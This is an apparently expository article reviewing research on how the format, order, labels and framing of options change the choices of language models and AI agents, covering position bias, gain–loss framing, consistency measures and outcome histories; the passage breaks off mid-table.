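# How the Presentation of Payoffs and Options Changes the Decisions of AI Agents

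## When do two presentations describe the same choice?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now choose from a list of products, a table of investments or a set of offers in a negotiation. They often choose differently when the same options appear in another form, such as a table instead of a sentence, a new order, another color, or losses in place of gains. That difference is an error only if the two forms describe the same choice, and sometimes they do not.

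A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next it computes a score, the logit, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If a question asks for the answer "A" or "B", the probability of each answer at a given temperature depends on the gap between the two logits. A model's "choice" is therefore usually a set of probabilities. At a temperature of 1, for example, a logit gap of 1 means that the favored letter comes up about 73% of the time. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models investment menus in this format. In one sample menu, option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, option B has 12% and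 20%, and the model replies with one letter.

An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to take actions in pursuit of a task. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) set up agents that shop. The agent receives an instruction in plain language, reads the visible part of a web page and picks one of nine actions, such as clicking, scrolling or typing into a field. Then it reads the page again. The episode ends when the agent puts a product in the cart or has taken ten actions. These agents read only text, but a vision-language model (VLM) also takes images, so the shading of a table or the size of a photograph can affect what it does.

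### Prospects and games

Much of the research uses small, artificial choices because the experimenter then knows exactly what each option is worth. A payoff is what the decision-maker receives or loses under a given outcome. A prospect is an option with uncertain outcomes, written as payoffs and their probabilities. A menu is the set of options on offer. The running example here is a menu from *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), which offers either $3 for sure or a gamble that pays $4 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise.

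We can compare the two options by their expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability, EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ. The gamble's expected value is 0.8 × $4 + 0.2 × $0 = $3.20, and the sure option's is $3.00. Someone who cares only about the long-run average takes the gamble, but someone who dislikes risk may well take the $3, which is not irrational.

In a game, the payoff also depends on what somebody else does. A payoff matrix lists each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, gave six VLMs a version with payoffs in dollars lost:

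| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A loses $1, B loses $1 | A loses $5, B loses $0 |
| A defects | A loses $0, B loses $5 | A loses $3, B loses $3 |

If player B cooperates, player A loses $1 by cooperating and nothing by defecting. If B defects, A loses $5 by cooperating and $3 by defecting. Defecting is better for A in either case, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. The same holds for B. Yet if both defect, they lose $3 each, when they could have lost $1 each by cooperating.

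The argument applies only to a single round. When players expect to meet again, defecting in one round can bring retaliation later, so cooperating can lead to a better outcome. Ong told the models that the game would repeat, so neither answer was simply wrong. The experiment could test whether the models' answers changed when the game itself stayed the same.

### One gamble in five forms

As a sentence, the running example reads: "Choose between an 80% chance of $4, otherwise nothing, and $3 for certain." As a table it looks like this:

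| Option | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 80% |
| A | $0 | 20% |
| B | $3 | 100% |

The table contains the same information as the sentence. It states the 20%, which a reader of the sentence has to work out by subtraction, so the table may make the arithmetic easier. A reader of either version can still write out the other without guessing.

Reversing the list gives "A: $3 for certain. B: $4 with probability 80%, otherwise nothing." The information is again the same, unless the order has a meaning, as it does in a list that runs from most to least recommended. But the sure $3 has moved to the top and is also now labeled A, so an experimenter who wants to know which change matters has to vary position and label separately.

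The fourth version presents the payoffs as losses: "You have just received $4. Choose between a 20% chance of losing all of it, otherwise losing nothing, and a certain loss of $1." As before, the risky option leaves the person with $4 (an 80% chance) or nothing (a 20% chance), and the certain loss leaves them with $3. The information is the same only because the opening sentence says that the person has received $4. Without that sentence, someone who has received nothing would have to choose between a 20% chance of losing $4 and a certain loss of $1, which is a worse pair of options.

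Some experiments leave the endowment out. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 language models on three pairs of prospects, each in a gain version and a loss version. In the gain version of one pair, the choice is between a 0.8 probability of gaining 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. The loss version puts the word "lose" before the same numbers and mentions no starting sum, so the two versions are different gambles. The paper's score for consistency across frames rewards taking one option in the gain version and the other in the loss version. This is right for an agent that maximizes expected payoff. But a cautious agent could take the certain gain of 3,500 and also the certain loss of 3,500, since the risky loss averages 4,000. It would score zero on that pair without contradicting itself.

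The fifth form is a record of past outcomes, with twenty payoffs from the gamble, mostly $4 and some zeros, next to twenty payments of $3. It does not carry the same information as the other forms. If the true odds are 80%, a random record of twenty draws contains exactly sixteen $4 payoffs only about 22% of the time. Roughly one record in five contains fourteen or fewer, which puts the gamble's recorded average below $3. An agent that relies on such a record and takes the $3 has switched for a good reason. Twenty payments of $3 also cannot establish that the next one is certain.

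Rare outcomes make the problem worse. Hertwig and colleagues describe 1,000 people who each draw twenty times from a source where an event has a 10% chance. Only 285 of them see the event twice, which matches the true odds, while 392 see it once or never. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, also caution that the frequencies people experience can differ from the objective probabilities. Ge and colleagues illustrate their format with a 70% chance of $100, shown as a record of twenty payoffs in which fifteen, or 75%, are $100. Records whose proportions matched the odds exactly would help, but the reader would still have to infer odds that the sentence states outright. When a model responds differently to the sentence and the record, part of the difference may come from having different information about the odds.

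### Description invariance

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) gives a classic statement of the principle behind these comparisons: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." This principle is called description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman considered it one of the two most compelling assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The other is that one should never take an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. They thought description invariance was so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

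Tversky and Kahneman treat two problems as the same if the decision-maker, on reflection, would see them as two descriptions of one problem. They also describe a procedure that would guarantee invariance, which is to convert every version into one standard form, such as a list of final amounts with their probabilities. This procedure also works as a practical test. The sentence, the table, the reversed list and the loss with its endowment all convert to the same list, which offers a choice between an 80% chance of $4 with a 20% chance of $0, and $3 for certain. The loss without the endowment converts to a different list. The record of outcomes can't be converted to a single list, because many different odds could have produced it.

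People often choose without converting gains and losses into final amounts. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. In final amounts, both groups were choosing between $400 for sure and an even chance of $500 or $300. In the gain version, 72% chose the sure option, compared with 36% in the loss version. A change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently is called a framing effect. Their more famous Asian disease problem has the same structure, with lives in place of dollars.

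Language models' answers are partly random, so the principle has to be restated in terms of probabilities. A model that picks option A 73% of the time will give different answers in about 39% of paired runs of the same prompt, but the probability of each option should stay fixed. *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (2026), a test of an AI decision model, requires that rephrasing the options not change the distribution of decisions. Buchanan and Foster use a special case that is easy to check. If labels A and B stand for the same portfolio, each should receive half the probability. *Prism-1* (2026) acknowledges that framing leads people to violate invariance, but still requires it of machine decisions. Whether a sensible agent should always meet that requirement is disputed.

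Traditional economic theory describes a decision only by the set A of available options. Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f)* (2008) adds a frame f, which is information that the chooser can observe and that affects the choice even though it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The paper's examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and the option that an online retailer has set as the default. The choice is then a function c(A, f), and description invariance means that c(A, f) = c(A, g) for any two frames f and g.

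The notation shows how an orderly procedure can still break the rule. An agent might go down a list and take the first option with an expected value above $2.50. Both options in the running example qualify, so it takes whichever comes first. Another agent might compare expected values but add a bonus of 25 cents to the default. With no default, it takes the gamble, at $3.20 against $3.00. If the sure $3 is the default, the comparison becomes $3.25 against $3.20, and the agent takes the sure $3. Anyone who knows the frame can predict either agent's choice. However, an observer who sees only the choices finds both options in the log and may conclude that the agent is indifferent between them. Salant and Rubinstein warn against this reading.

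### Three kinds of change

Some changes are purely formal: they alter the order, labels, typeface or color, and a simple program could make and undo them without understanding the options. Ong's color experiment made such a change. It used two images of a payoff matrix with every number in the same place. One image had the mutual-cooperation cell in green and the mutual-defection cell in red, and the other swapped the colors. The colors give no information about the payoffs. Even if green acts as a hint because it means "go" to most readers, human or machine, a model that follows the hint is not responding to the game.

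Equivalent rewording, such as restating gains as losses, takes more work to recognize because the reader must do some arithmetic to see that the two versions match. They are equivalent only if the text supplies every number needed for that arithmetic. Most disputes over whether an experiment has found a true framing effect start because the text leaves out the endowment or the remainder.

Added cues, such as a preselected option or a badge, put something new on the screen. Designers call the whole arrangement, including order, defaults and emphasis, the choice architecture. A nudge is a feature of this arrangement that steers choice without removing options or changing their payoffs. Cherep and colleagues inserted ten such messages under product titles, including "This product is a best seller!" and a notice that the product is a limited edition. Several of the ten fit the definition badly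 because they change the payoffs. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes what the buyer gets, free shipping changes what the buyer pays, and a no-returns condition takes away something of value. The best-seller message may also give the buyer weak evidence of quality.

Salant and Rubinstein's notation would allow all of these as frames, but they caution that information relevant to a rational assessment of the options should not count as a frame. So a changed choice means different things in different experiments. An agent that switches because two lines have traded places has clearly violated invariance, but if it switches because of a badge, someone still has to show that the badge was uninformative or that the agent gave it far more weight than it deserved.

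### Who controls the display

The effects of presentation matter more when models act for people than when they only answer questionnaires. Buchanan and Foster cite work in which language models negotiate on behalf of a principal (the person or firm they act for) and advise households on saving and investing. Cherep and colleagues observe that delegating a task assumes decisions that do not depend on arbitrary ordering or irrelevant framing. The principal rarely controls how the options are presented; a retailer, a broker or the other side of the negotiation does. If the presentation changes the agent's choice, whoever controls it gains influence over the principal's money without offering a better product, lowering the price or lying. In the running example, a display that moves an agent from the gamble to the sure $3 costs the principal 20 cents on average, or $200 over a thousand such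 choices. Human shoppers have some protection because the effect of a frame can wear off. In *Contracts with Framing*, Salant and Siegel (2018) describe frames as payoff-irrelevant inputs that buyers encounter only at the point of sale, and expect the added attraction to be temporary, so a buyer may reconsider at home and return the goods. An agent that has placed the order and closed the page will not reconsider unless someone has programmed it to review the purchase.

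## How is an effect of presentation measured?

In the basic experiment, researchers show a model the same menu twice, change one feature of the display the second time, and compare the answers. Because language models choose partly at random, some answers will differ even when the display stays the same. A model may also favor one position in the menu, and this bias can override a weak preference while leaving a strong one intact. Buchanan and Foster address both problems by measuring the logits behind the answers when they can.

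### One-token choices between portfolios

Their twelve models, all available in June 2026, answer without extended reasoning. Seven are open-weight, which means anyone can download them and inspect their logits: Gemma 2 (9B) and Gemma 4 (31B) from Google, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) from Meta, Ministral 3 (8B) from Mistral, and Qwen3 (8B and 14B) from Alibaba. B stands for billion parameters. The other five are closed: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

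Each prompt follows the pattern of the sample menu described earlier and ends with "I choose Option", so that the next token is the choice. Returns range from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The prompt does not specify how much risk to accept, because the experiment is meant to reveal the model's default. To estimate risk attitudes, Buchanan and Foster gave the open-weight models 680 menus and the closed models 400, each in two layouts. They obtained exact logits from the open-weight models in a single pass, but for the closed models they asked each question 20 times and worked from the answers.

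Strong preferences are hard to measure from 20 answers. A model that picks one portfolio 99% of the time will give 20 identical answers in about 82% of batches, so it will usually look the same as a model that always picks it. The most informative menus for a closed model are therefore those where it is nearly indifferent between the options.

### Softmax as a random utility model

Economists often describe noisy human choices with a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock and the person takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax is exactly such a rule. Write the total for token i as

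Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where uᵢ and τ are the logit and the temperature, as before, and the shocks εᵢ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. This is a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a draw below ε is exp(−e^(−ε)).

Token i wins if εⱼ < (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ + εᵢ for every other token j. For a given value of εᵢ, the probability of this is the product of the Gumbel probabilities for all the other tokens. To average over the possible values of εᵢ, substitute t = e^(−εᵢ) and write K for Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ), with i itself included in the sum. The whole expression then reduces to one integral:

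P(i) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−Kt) dt = 1/K = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

This is the softmax formula, with the logits as utilities and the temperature setting the size of the shocks. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but they can read an open-weight model's logits directly.

The proof works for any logits, including those of a model with no stable preferences at all, since some set of utilities will always fit the answer to a single menu. Whether the logits behave like preferences depends on how well they hold together across many menus and layouts. Buchanan and Foster test this with a specific utility formula:

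V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. At β = 0 only the expected return counts, and a higher β penalizes a risky portfolio more heavily. Two further terms connect utility to the logits. The scale κ is the number of logits that one unit of utility is worth, and the position term α is a bonus for the option that comes first and carries the label A. The logit gap between the first option and the second is then

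Δu = α + κΔV = α + κ(Δμ − βΔR)

In a regression of the measured gaps on Δμ and ΔR, the slope on Δμ is κ and the slope on ΔR is −κβ. Dividing the ΔR slope by the Δμ slope and reversing the sign gives β.

The sample menu in the previous section has one portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and another with 12% and 20%. R is 125 for the first and 544 for the second. If β is 0.005, their utilities are about 4.4 and 9.3, a difference of 4.9. With κ at 0.2, that difference amounts to about one logit in favor of the 12% portfolio. The 5% portfolio would have the higher utility only if β were above 7/419, or about 0.017. The estimates of β for the twelve models range from about 0.003 to 0.011. By these estimates, all twelve are risk averse, but each would favor the 12% portfolio if position had no effect.

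### Mirrored menus

To separate position from preference, Buchanan and Foster also show each menu in mirrored form, with the two portfolios exchanged. If the portfolio that the model favors comes first, the gap between first and second slot is α + κΔV. If it comes second, the gap is α − κΔV. Half the difference between the two gaps recovers the preference, and half their sum recovers the position term:

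½[(α + κΔV) − (α − κΔV)] = κΔV

½[(α + κΔV) + (α − κΔV)] = α

Suppose that α is 1.4. The table shows what happens with a weak preference and with a strong one.

| Preference, κΔV | Gap with favored portfolio first | Gap with favored portfolio second | More likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | The first slot, both times |
| 6.0 | 7.4 | −4.6 | The favored portfolio, both times |

Position determines which answer is likelier whenever |α| is greater than |κΔV|. The preference in the top row is real, but it can't be detected from the likelier answer in each layout alone.

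Many experimenters randomize the order and average the choices, which is a weaker remedy. At a temperature of 1, the model in the top row picks its favored portfolio 92% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, for an average of 66%. Without any position term, it would pick that portfolio 73% of the time. Averaging stops position from favoring either portfolio but makes the model look closer to indifferent than it is. Experimenters have to make the correction on the logits, or on log-odds estimated from enough answers.

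It also assumes that the bonus for the first slot is the same in both layouts of a menu, though the bonus can vary widely between menus. For Qwen3-8B, Buchanan and Foster estimate α at about +0.3 on their main set of menus and about −1.0 on random sets drawn from the same grid of portfolios. They therefore treat α as an average over the menus tested, and anyone reporting that a model "favors the first option" should specify which menus were used.

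A simpler measure is the position-determined rate, the share of mirrored pairs in which the model picks the same slot both times. The top row of the table would count toward it and the bottom row would not. The rate depends on how many close calls the experimenter includes, so rates from different sets of menus are hard to compare. Measuring it also requires logits or a majority over many runs, because with single sampled answers, an indifferent model with no position bias would pick the same slot in half of all pairs.

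### Scores for consistency

The reflexivity index puts a number on the special case in which both labels describe the same portfolio:

Reflexivity = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)) = 2 / (1 + exp(|Δu|/τ))

A score of 1 means that the model is equally likely to pick either label, and a score near 0 means that it nearly always picks the same one. A gap of 1.4 logits at a temperature of 1 gives a score of 0.40. The index doesn't show which label the model favors, or whether the bias would persist if the options really differed. Qwen3-14B scores 0.001, which corresponds to a gap of about 7.6 logits, although its α on the main menus is only about 1.4. Its bias toward one slot is evidently far stronger when the options are otherwise identical. Buchanan and Foster point out that the investor loses nothing, since both labels lead to the same portfolio. If the options were identical products from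 two sellers, however, the bias would affect how much each seller sold.

Ge and colleagues work from sampled answers. They ask each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and record p, the share of valid answers that pick a given prospect. Their order consistency score is

Order consistency = 1 − average of |p(original order) − p(reversed order)|

A model that always takes the first option scores 0, while one that chooses by coin toss should score 1, because order doesn't affect its choices. The score is therefore reported with decisiveness, the average of the larger of p and 1 − p, which is only 0.5 for the coin-tossing model.

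In practice the coin-tosser would score about 0.82 on order, on average, rather than 1, because the shares from ten tosses in each order differ by about 0.18 on average. Random variation therefore lowers the score of any model that is less than fully decisive. This complicates the comparison between Ge and colleagues' two groups, because their conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, were generally less decisive than their reasoning models. Some of the gap in order consistency will be noise, though noise alone could not bring a score much below 0.8.

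Their frame consistency score compares gain and loss versions:

Frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

The "1 −" in front of p(loss) accounts for the switch that an expected-payoff maximizer makes between the paper's gain and loss gambles. The formula would be wrong if both versions described the same final payoffs. In the running example, an agent that takes the gamble over the sure $3 should also take it when the same final amounts are presented as losses from a $4 endowment. This agent has p = 1 in both versions, so it would score 0 even though it is perfectly consistent. The right comparison for such menus is |p(gain) − p(loss)|.

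### Flip rates and their baselines

The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when only the presentation changes. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compute it for moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They sample several answers to each version and take the majority as the decision.

A flip rate does not measure how far the probabilities moved. With two options, a move from 51% to 49% on one of them counts as a flip, but a move from 95% to 55% does not. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the absolute change in the probability of each option, which is 0.04 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. A flip rate also does not show the direction of the changes. If ten decisions move from the safe option to the risky one and ten move back, all twenty count as flips, even though the model is no more or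 less cautious overall. A test for a gain–loss effect therefore also needs to measure the change in the share of risky choices.

Any rewording will flip some decisions, so a flip rate has to be compared with a baseline. Hwang and colleagues use the flip rate under neutral paraphrasing. With Llama-3.1-8B, retelling a scenario in language that stressed particular values flipped 39.9% of decisions, compared with 18.0% for neutral paraphrases. Describing one option more vividly flipped 17.4%, compared with a baseline of 18.5%. Without the baseline, the 17.4% would look like a sizable effect of vivid language.

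Vivid wording flipped no more decisions than neutral paraphrases did, but it seemed to shift the model's probabilities further. When Hwang and colleagues counted only flips with a total shift in probability of at least 0.3, vivid wording flipped 9.2% of decisions and neutral paraphrases flipped 1.0%. The paraphrases are an imperfect baseline, because the vivid wording always favored the option the model had originally rejected, while the paraphrases favored neither option. The design therefore measures how often a push against the model's first choice succeeds, which is probably more often than a randomly chosen frame would change the decision.

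Repeating the identical prompt gives a stricter baseline because it separates randomness in the answers from sensitivity to wording. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three frontier models departed from their usual clinical decision in about 3% of identical repeats and in fewer than 9% of trials with paraphrased cases, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They departed from it much more often when the ethical considerations were reversed. This control is valuable because a model whose answers did not depend on the case would also rarely change its decision. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) applies the repeat baseline to gain and loss frames. Repeated answers to the same frame disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons, while answers to different frames disagreed in 34.32%, so randomness can explain only a small part of the disagreement between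 frames.

An identity from Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, shows how noise and real change combine. They apply it to successive rounds of a game, but it works equally well for two presentations of a menu. If a model picks option A with probability p under one presentation and q under the other, the chance that two single answers differ is

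p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = (p − q)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the effect of presentation, and the other two are noise. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, single answers differ 42% of the time, but 33 of those 42 percentage points are noise. A 30-point change in the probability of a choice adds only nine points to the flip rate. Comparing the two probabilities directly shows the effect much more clearly than counting flips between single answers.

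One pair of prompts may also give an unrepresentative result. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), the gap between gain and loss wording for GPT-4o-mini differed by 35 to 48 points from one paraphrased version to another. For null results, the paper sets a margin of 10 points in either direction and calls a result inconclusive if the confidence interval extends past it. The interval for one group of human decisions ran from −4 to 16 points, which includes zero, so a conventional test would find no significant effect, but it also includes effects large enough to matter.

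### Other explanations for a changed choice

**Labels and positions.** In Buchanan and Foster's mirrored menus, the portfolios swap positions, but the label A always comes first. Their α therefore combines a preference for the first position with a preference for the letter A. Separating the two requires four layouts, with each portfolio labeled A or B and A listed first or second. Suppose that being first adds 1.0 logits to an option and being labeled A adds 0.4. Averaged over the two portfolios, the gap between A and B is 1.4 when A comes first and −0.6 when it comes second. Half the sum of these gaps is the label effect, 0.4, and half the difference is the position effect, 1.0. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they used randomly chosen tokens as labels, which suggests that the letter contributes little in their setting.

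A model may refuse to choose or give an answer that the experimenter's software can't read. If this happens more often under one presentation, the valid answers are no longer comparable. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) collected 1,640 responses to each of two logically equivalent prompts, of which 98 were invalid for the first prompt and 166 for the second. Option B's share of all responses rose from 4.3% under the first prompt to 68.8% under the second, a change of 64.5 points. Among valid responses only, the change is 72 points. Even if every invalid answer is counted against the effect, the change is still 58.5 points, so invalid answers can't explain it. They could explain an effect of three or four points, because the rates of invalid answers differ by about four points.

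Buchanan and Foster track the same problem with a completeness index, the total probability that a model puts on the permitted labels. The index was close to 1 for most models but only 0.76 for Llama-3.1-70B, which put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Ge and colleagues mark unreadable answers as invalid and calculate the share of each choice from the rest. This is reasonable if few answers are invalid, but the number of invalid answers should be reported separately for each presentation.

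A model can choose differently from a table than from a sentence because it misreads the payoffs, for example by confusing two columns, even if its attitude to risk is the same in both. Experimenters can check for this by including menus with an obviously better option. Buchanan and Foster included pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and after the mirror correction all twelve models favored it every time. This makes gross misreading unlikely for their prompts, but the result doesn't carry over to other formats, so an experimenter who adds a table or an image needs to repeat the check with that format. Experimenters can also ask the model to state the payoffs for each option, in a separate run because asking in the same run could change the choice.

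### A design without counterbalancing

The experiment by Lorè and colleagues shows how hard it can be to interpret a result when labels and order stay fixed. They had four small open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) play 19,200 ten-round matches in pairs, across four games that included the prisoner's dilemma. In half the matches, the players could send each other a short, nonbinding message ("cheap talk" in game theory) before every round. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

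In every game, A was the label for the action that paid both players more if both chose it. The instructions always named A before B and listed the payoffs in the same order, starting with the outcome in which both choose A. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rerun the matches with the labels swapped, the options reversed or the payoff lines rearranged, and call the effect of such changes an unresolved question.

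The main finding is partly protected from a bias toward one letter, because the switching rate counts a run of A's the same as a run of B's. A simple preference for A would also make players repeat themselves, but without messages they tended to switch. Qwen's players changed action at every opportunity in 91.5% of cases. They alternated almost perfectly even in Harmony, a game where A pays more whatever the other player does. Lorè and colleagues suggest that a tendency to avoid the most recent letter could produce this pattern, but they did not vary how earlier rounds appeared in the prompt. The switching that messages reduced may itself have been an effect of presentation.

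Their finding about which action players settled on is more open to another explanation. Messages raised the share of A choices by 18 to 23 points, depending on the game, and also raised average payoffs. The messages may have made players more cooperative, or they may have strengthened a tendency to choose whichever option came first. One follow-up test gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. When Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with unrelated sentences about the sky and the grass, Qwen's expected switching still fell by 7.4 points, compared with 12.9 for the real message. But the same sentences increased switching when the prompt attributed them to the partner, so extra text does not always have the same effect.

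Invalid answers had little effect on the results. The software recorded any unreadable action as B, which could have distorted the results, but only 39 matches contained an error of any kind. The main analysis excluded these matches, and including them changed none of the 96 comparisons between matches with and without messages. This check doesn't test whether the action labels influenced the players. To test that, the experimenters could randomize for each match which action is called A, which action the instructions name first and how the payoff lines are ordered. Cooperation would be the better explanation if messages still moved players toward the mutually better action when it was labeled B, while the label would be the better explanation if players moved toward A whatever it stood for.

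## Do tables, sentences and outcome histories lead to different choices?

Changing the format of a menu can change a model's choice, but rewording a sentence often changes it just as much. Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio experiment on the seven open-weight models with two other prompts. One prompt replaces the sentences with labeled fields, as in "A: expected return = 5%; standard deviation = 10%." Buchanan and Foster call this a compact table, but it is a list with one line per portfolio, not a grid. The other prompt keeps full sentences and changes a few words, such as "select" for "choose", so it can serve as a paraphrase baseline. These are the estimates of risk aversion, β, under the three prompts:

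| Model | Original sentences | Field list | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

The field list nearly erased Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion, cut Ministral's by more than half, and hardly changed Gemma 4's. But the reworded sentences lowered Ministral's to the same value as the list did, so its shift is not clearly an effect of format. In the other six models, the rewording moved β further than the list did, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where the list had the larger effect. The original estimate for Llama 3.1 8B used only 200 pairs of menus, compared with 680 for the other models, but a separate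 random sample of 680 pairs gave a similar value of 0.0096.

For example, suppose one portfolio has a 6% return and a 15% standard deviation, and another has 10% and 30%. R, the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation, is 261 for the first and 1,000 for the second. The riskier portfolio has the higher utility if β is below the difference in returns divided by the difference in R, or 4/739 (about 0.0054). Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral should therefore lean toward the safer portfolio when they read the original sentences and toward the riskier one when they read the list. Gemma 4 should lean toward the riskier one in both formats.

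The size of the shift also depends on κ, the number of logits that one unit of utility is worth. At a temperature of 1 and without position bias, Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply these chances of taking the riskier portfolio:

| Model | Original sentences | Field list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 52% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 39% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 70% |

Llama's estimated risk aversion (β) fell by a factor of 60, but its choice probability changes by only five percentage points because its κ is tiny and it has no strong preference for either portfolio. Gemma's β barely changed, but its choice probability changes by four points because its κ fell from 1.48 to 1.16. A change in β alone is therefore a poor guide to how much behavior changes. Llama's shift is larger when the portfolios differ more. When one portfolio has an expected return of 2% and a standard deviation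 of 10%, and the other has 18% and 55%, Llama's chance of choosing the riskier one rises from 37% to 58%. If a developer sets the temperature near zero, so that the model always gives its more likely answer, even Llama's five-point shift reverses the choice.

Misreading probably doesn't explain these shifts. Buchanan and Foster repeated their check with obviously better portfolios under both new prompts, and all seven models favored the better portfolio every time. The list did change how evenly some models treated two labels for the same portfolio. Ministral's reflexivity index rose from 0.09 to 0.72, while Gemma 2's fell from 0.80 to 0.49. A test of format therefore needs mirrored menus in each format, because a position-bias correction estimated from sentences may be wrong for a list.

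### Stated odds and past outcomes

A history of past outcomes changes the task more than a list of fields does, because the reader has to estimate the odds. Ge and colleagues compared the two forms in February 2026. Their 20 models were seven that they call frontier models, seven from the open-weight Qwen and Olmo families with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and six intermediate training checkpoints of Olmo 3. The sample is therefore less varied than 20 unrelated models would be. They also gave the same menus to 360 people in the United States.

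The experiment uses three pairs of prospects: the pair described earlier (a 0.8 probability of 5,000 against a certain 3,500), a 0.33 probability of 100 against a 0.34 probability of 96, and a 0.10 probability of 7 against a 0.20 probability of 4. Ge and colleagues showed each model every pair with the odds stated, and also as four random histories of 20 payoffs and four of 100. They also varied the order of the options, used both gains and losses, and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one, for a total of 324 questions per model.

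Ge and colleagues measured how closely each model's choices correlated with those of an agent that always maximizes expected payoff. The correlation fell for all seven frontier models when they read outcome histories. It fell only a little for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a lot for the four models that the researchers class as conversational (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5). It also fell a lot for most of the Qwen and Olmo models, including those trained to reason, though it stayed higher for models with 30 or 32 billion parameters than for those with 7 billion. The researchers conclude that reasoning models behave similarly under both forms, which fits the frontier models much better than the Qwen and Olmo models.

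Part of the change is that some models respond less to differences in value when they see outcome histories instead of stated odds. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula in which one parameter measures how strongly a difference in value between two prospects affects the choice. For gains, Claude Haiku 4.5's parameter fell from 221 with stated odds to 4.8 with histories. If one prospect is better by 0.02, on a scale where the largest payoff is 1, the model would pick it about 99% of the time at 221 and about 52% at 4.8. GPT-5.1's parameter fell from 1,000 to 460, which would make almost no difference to such a choice. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the fitted values as precise, because several reached the limits set by the fitting procedure.

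People also choose differently when they learn odds from experience instead of reading them, which psychologists call the description–experience gap. In the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues that made the gap well known, 36% of people who read the odds in the running example preferred the gamble to the sure $3, compared with 88% of those who learned about the options by drawing outcomes one at a time. A common explanation is that people give a rare outcome, here the 20% chance of nothing, too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it by sampling.

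In Ge and colleagues' data, outcome histories moved people toward the choices that maximize expected payoff and moved models away from them. The models' choices became more similar to people's, but for the reasoning models, Ge and colleagues attribute this largely to the change in the human choices. A model that reads a finished list of outcomes is also doing something different from a person who decides when to stop sampling, so the gap between choices from descriptions and choices from histories may have different causes in models and people.

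### How much of the gap is sampling error?

As in the running example, a random history can favor the prospect with the lower expected payoff. The table gives the approximate chance of this when each prospect has its own separately drawn history and the agent chooses the one with the higher recorded average.

| Pair | Expected payoffs | 20 outcomes | 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 33%, or 96 at 34% | 33.00 and 32.64 | 46% | 47% |
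| 5,000 at 80%, or 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | 9% | under 1% |
| 7 at 10%, or 4 at 20% | 0.70 and 0.80 | 41% | 35% |

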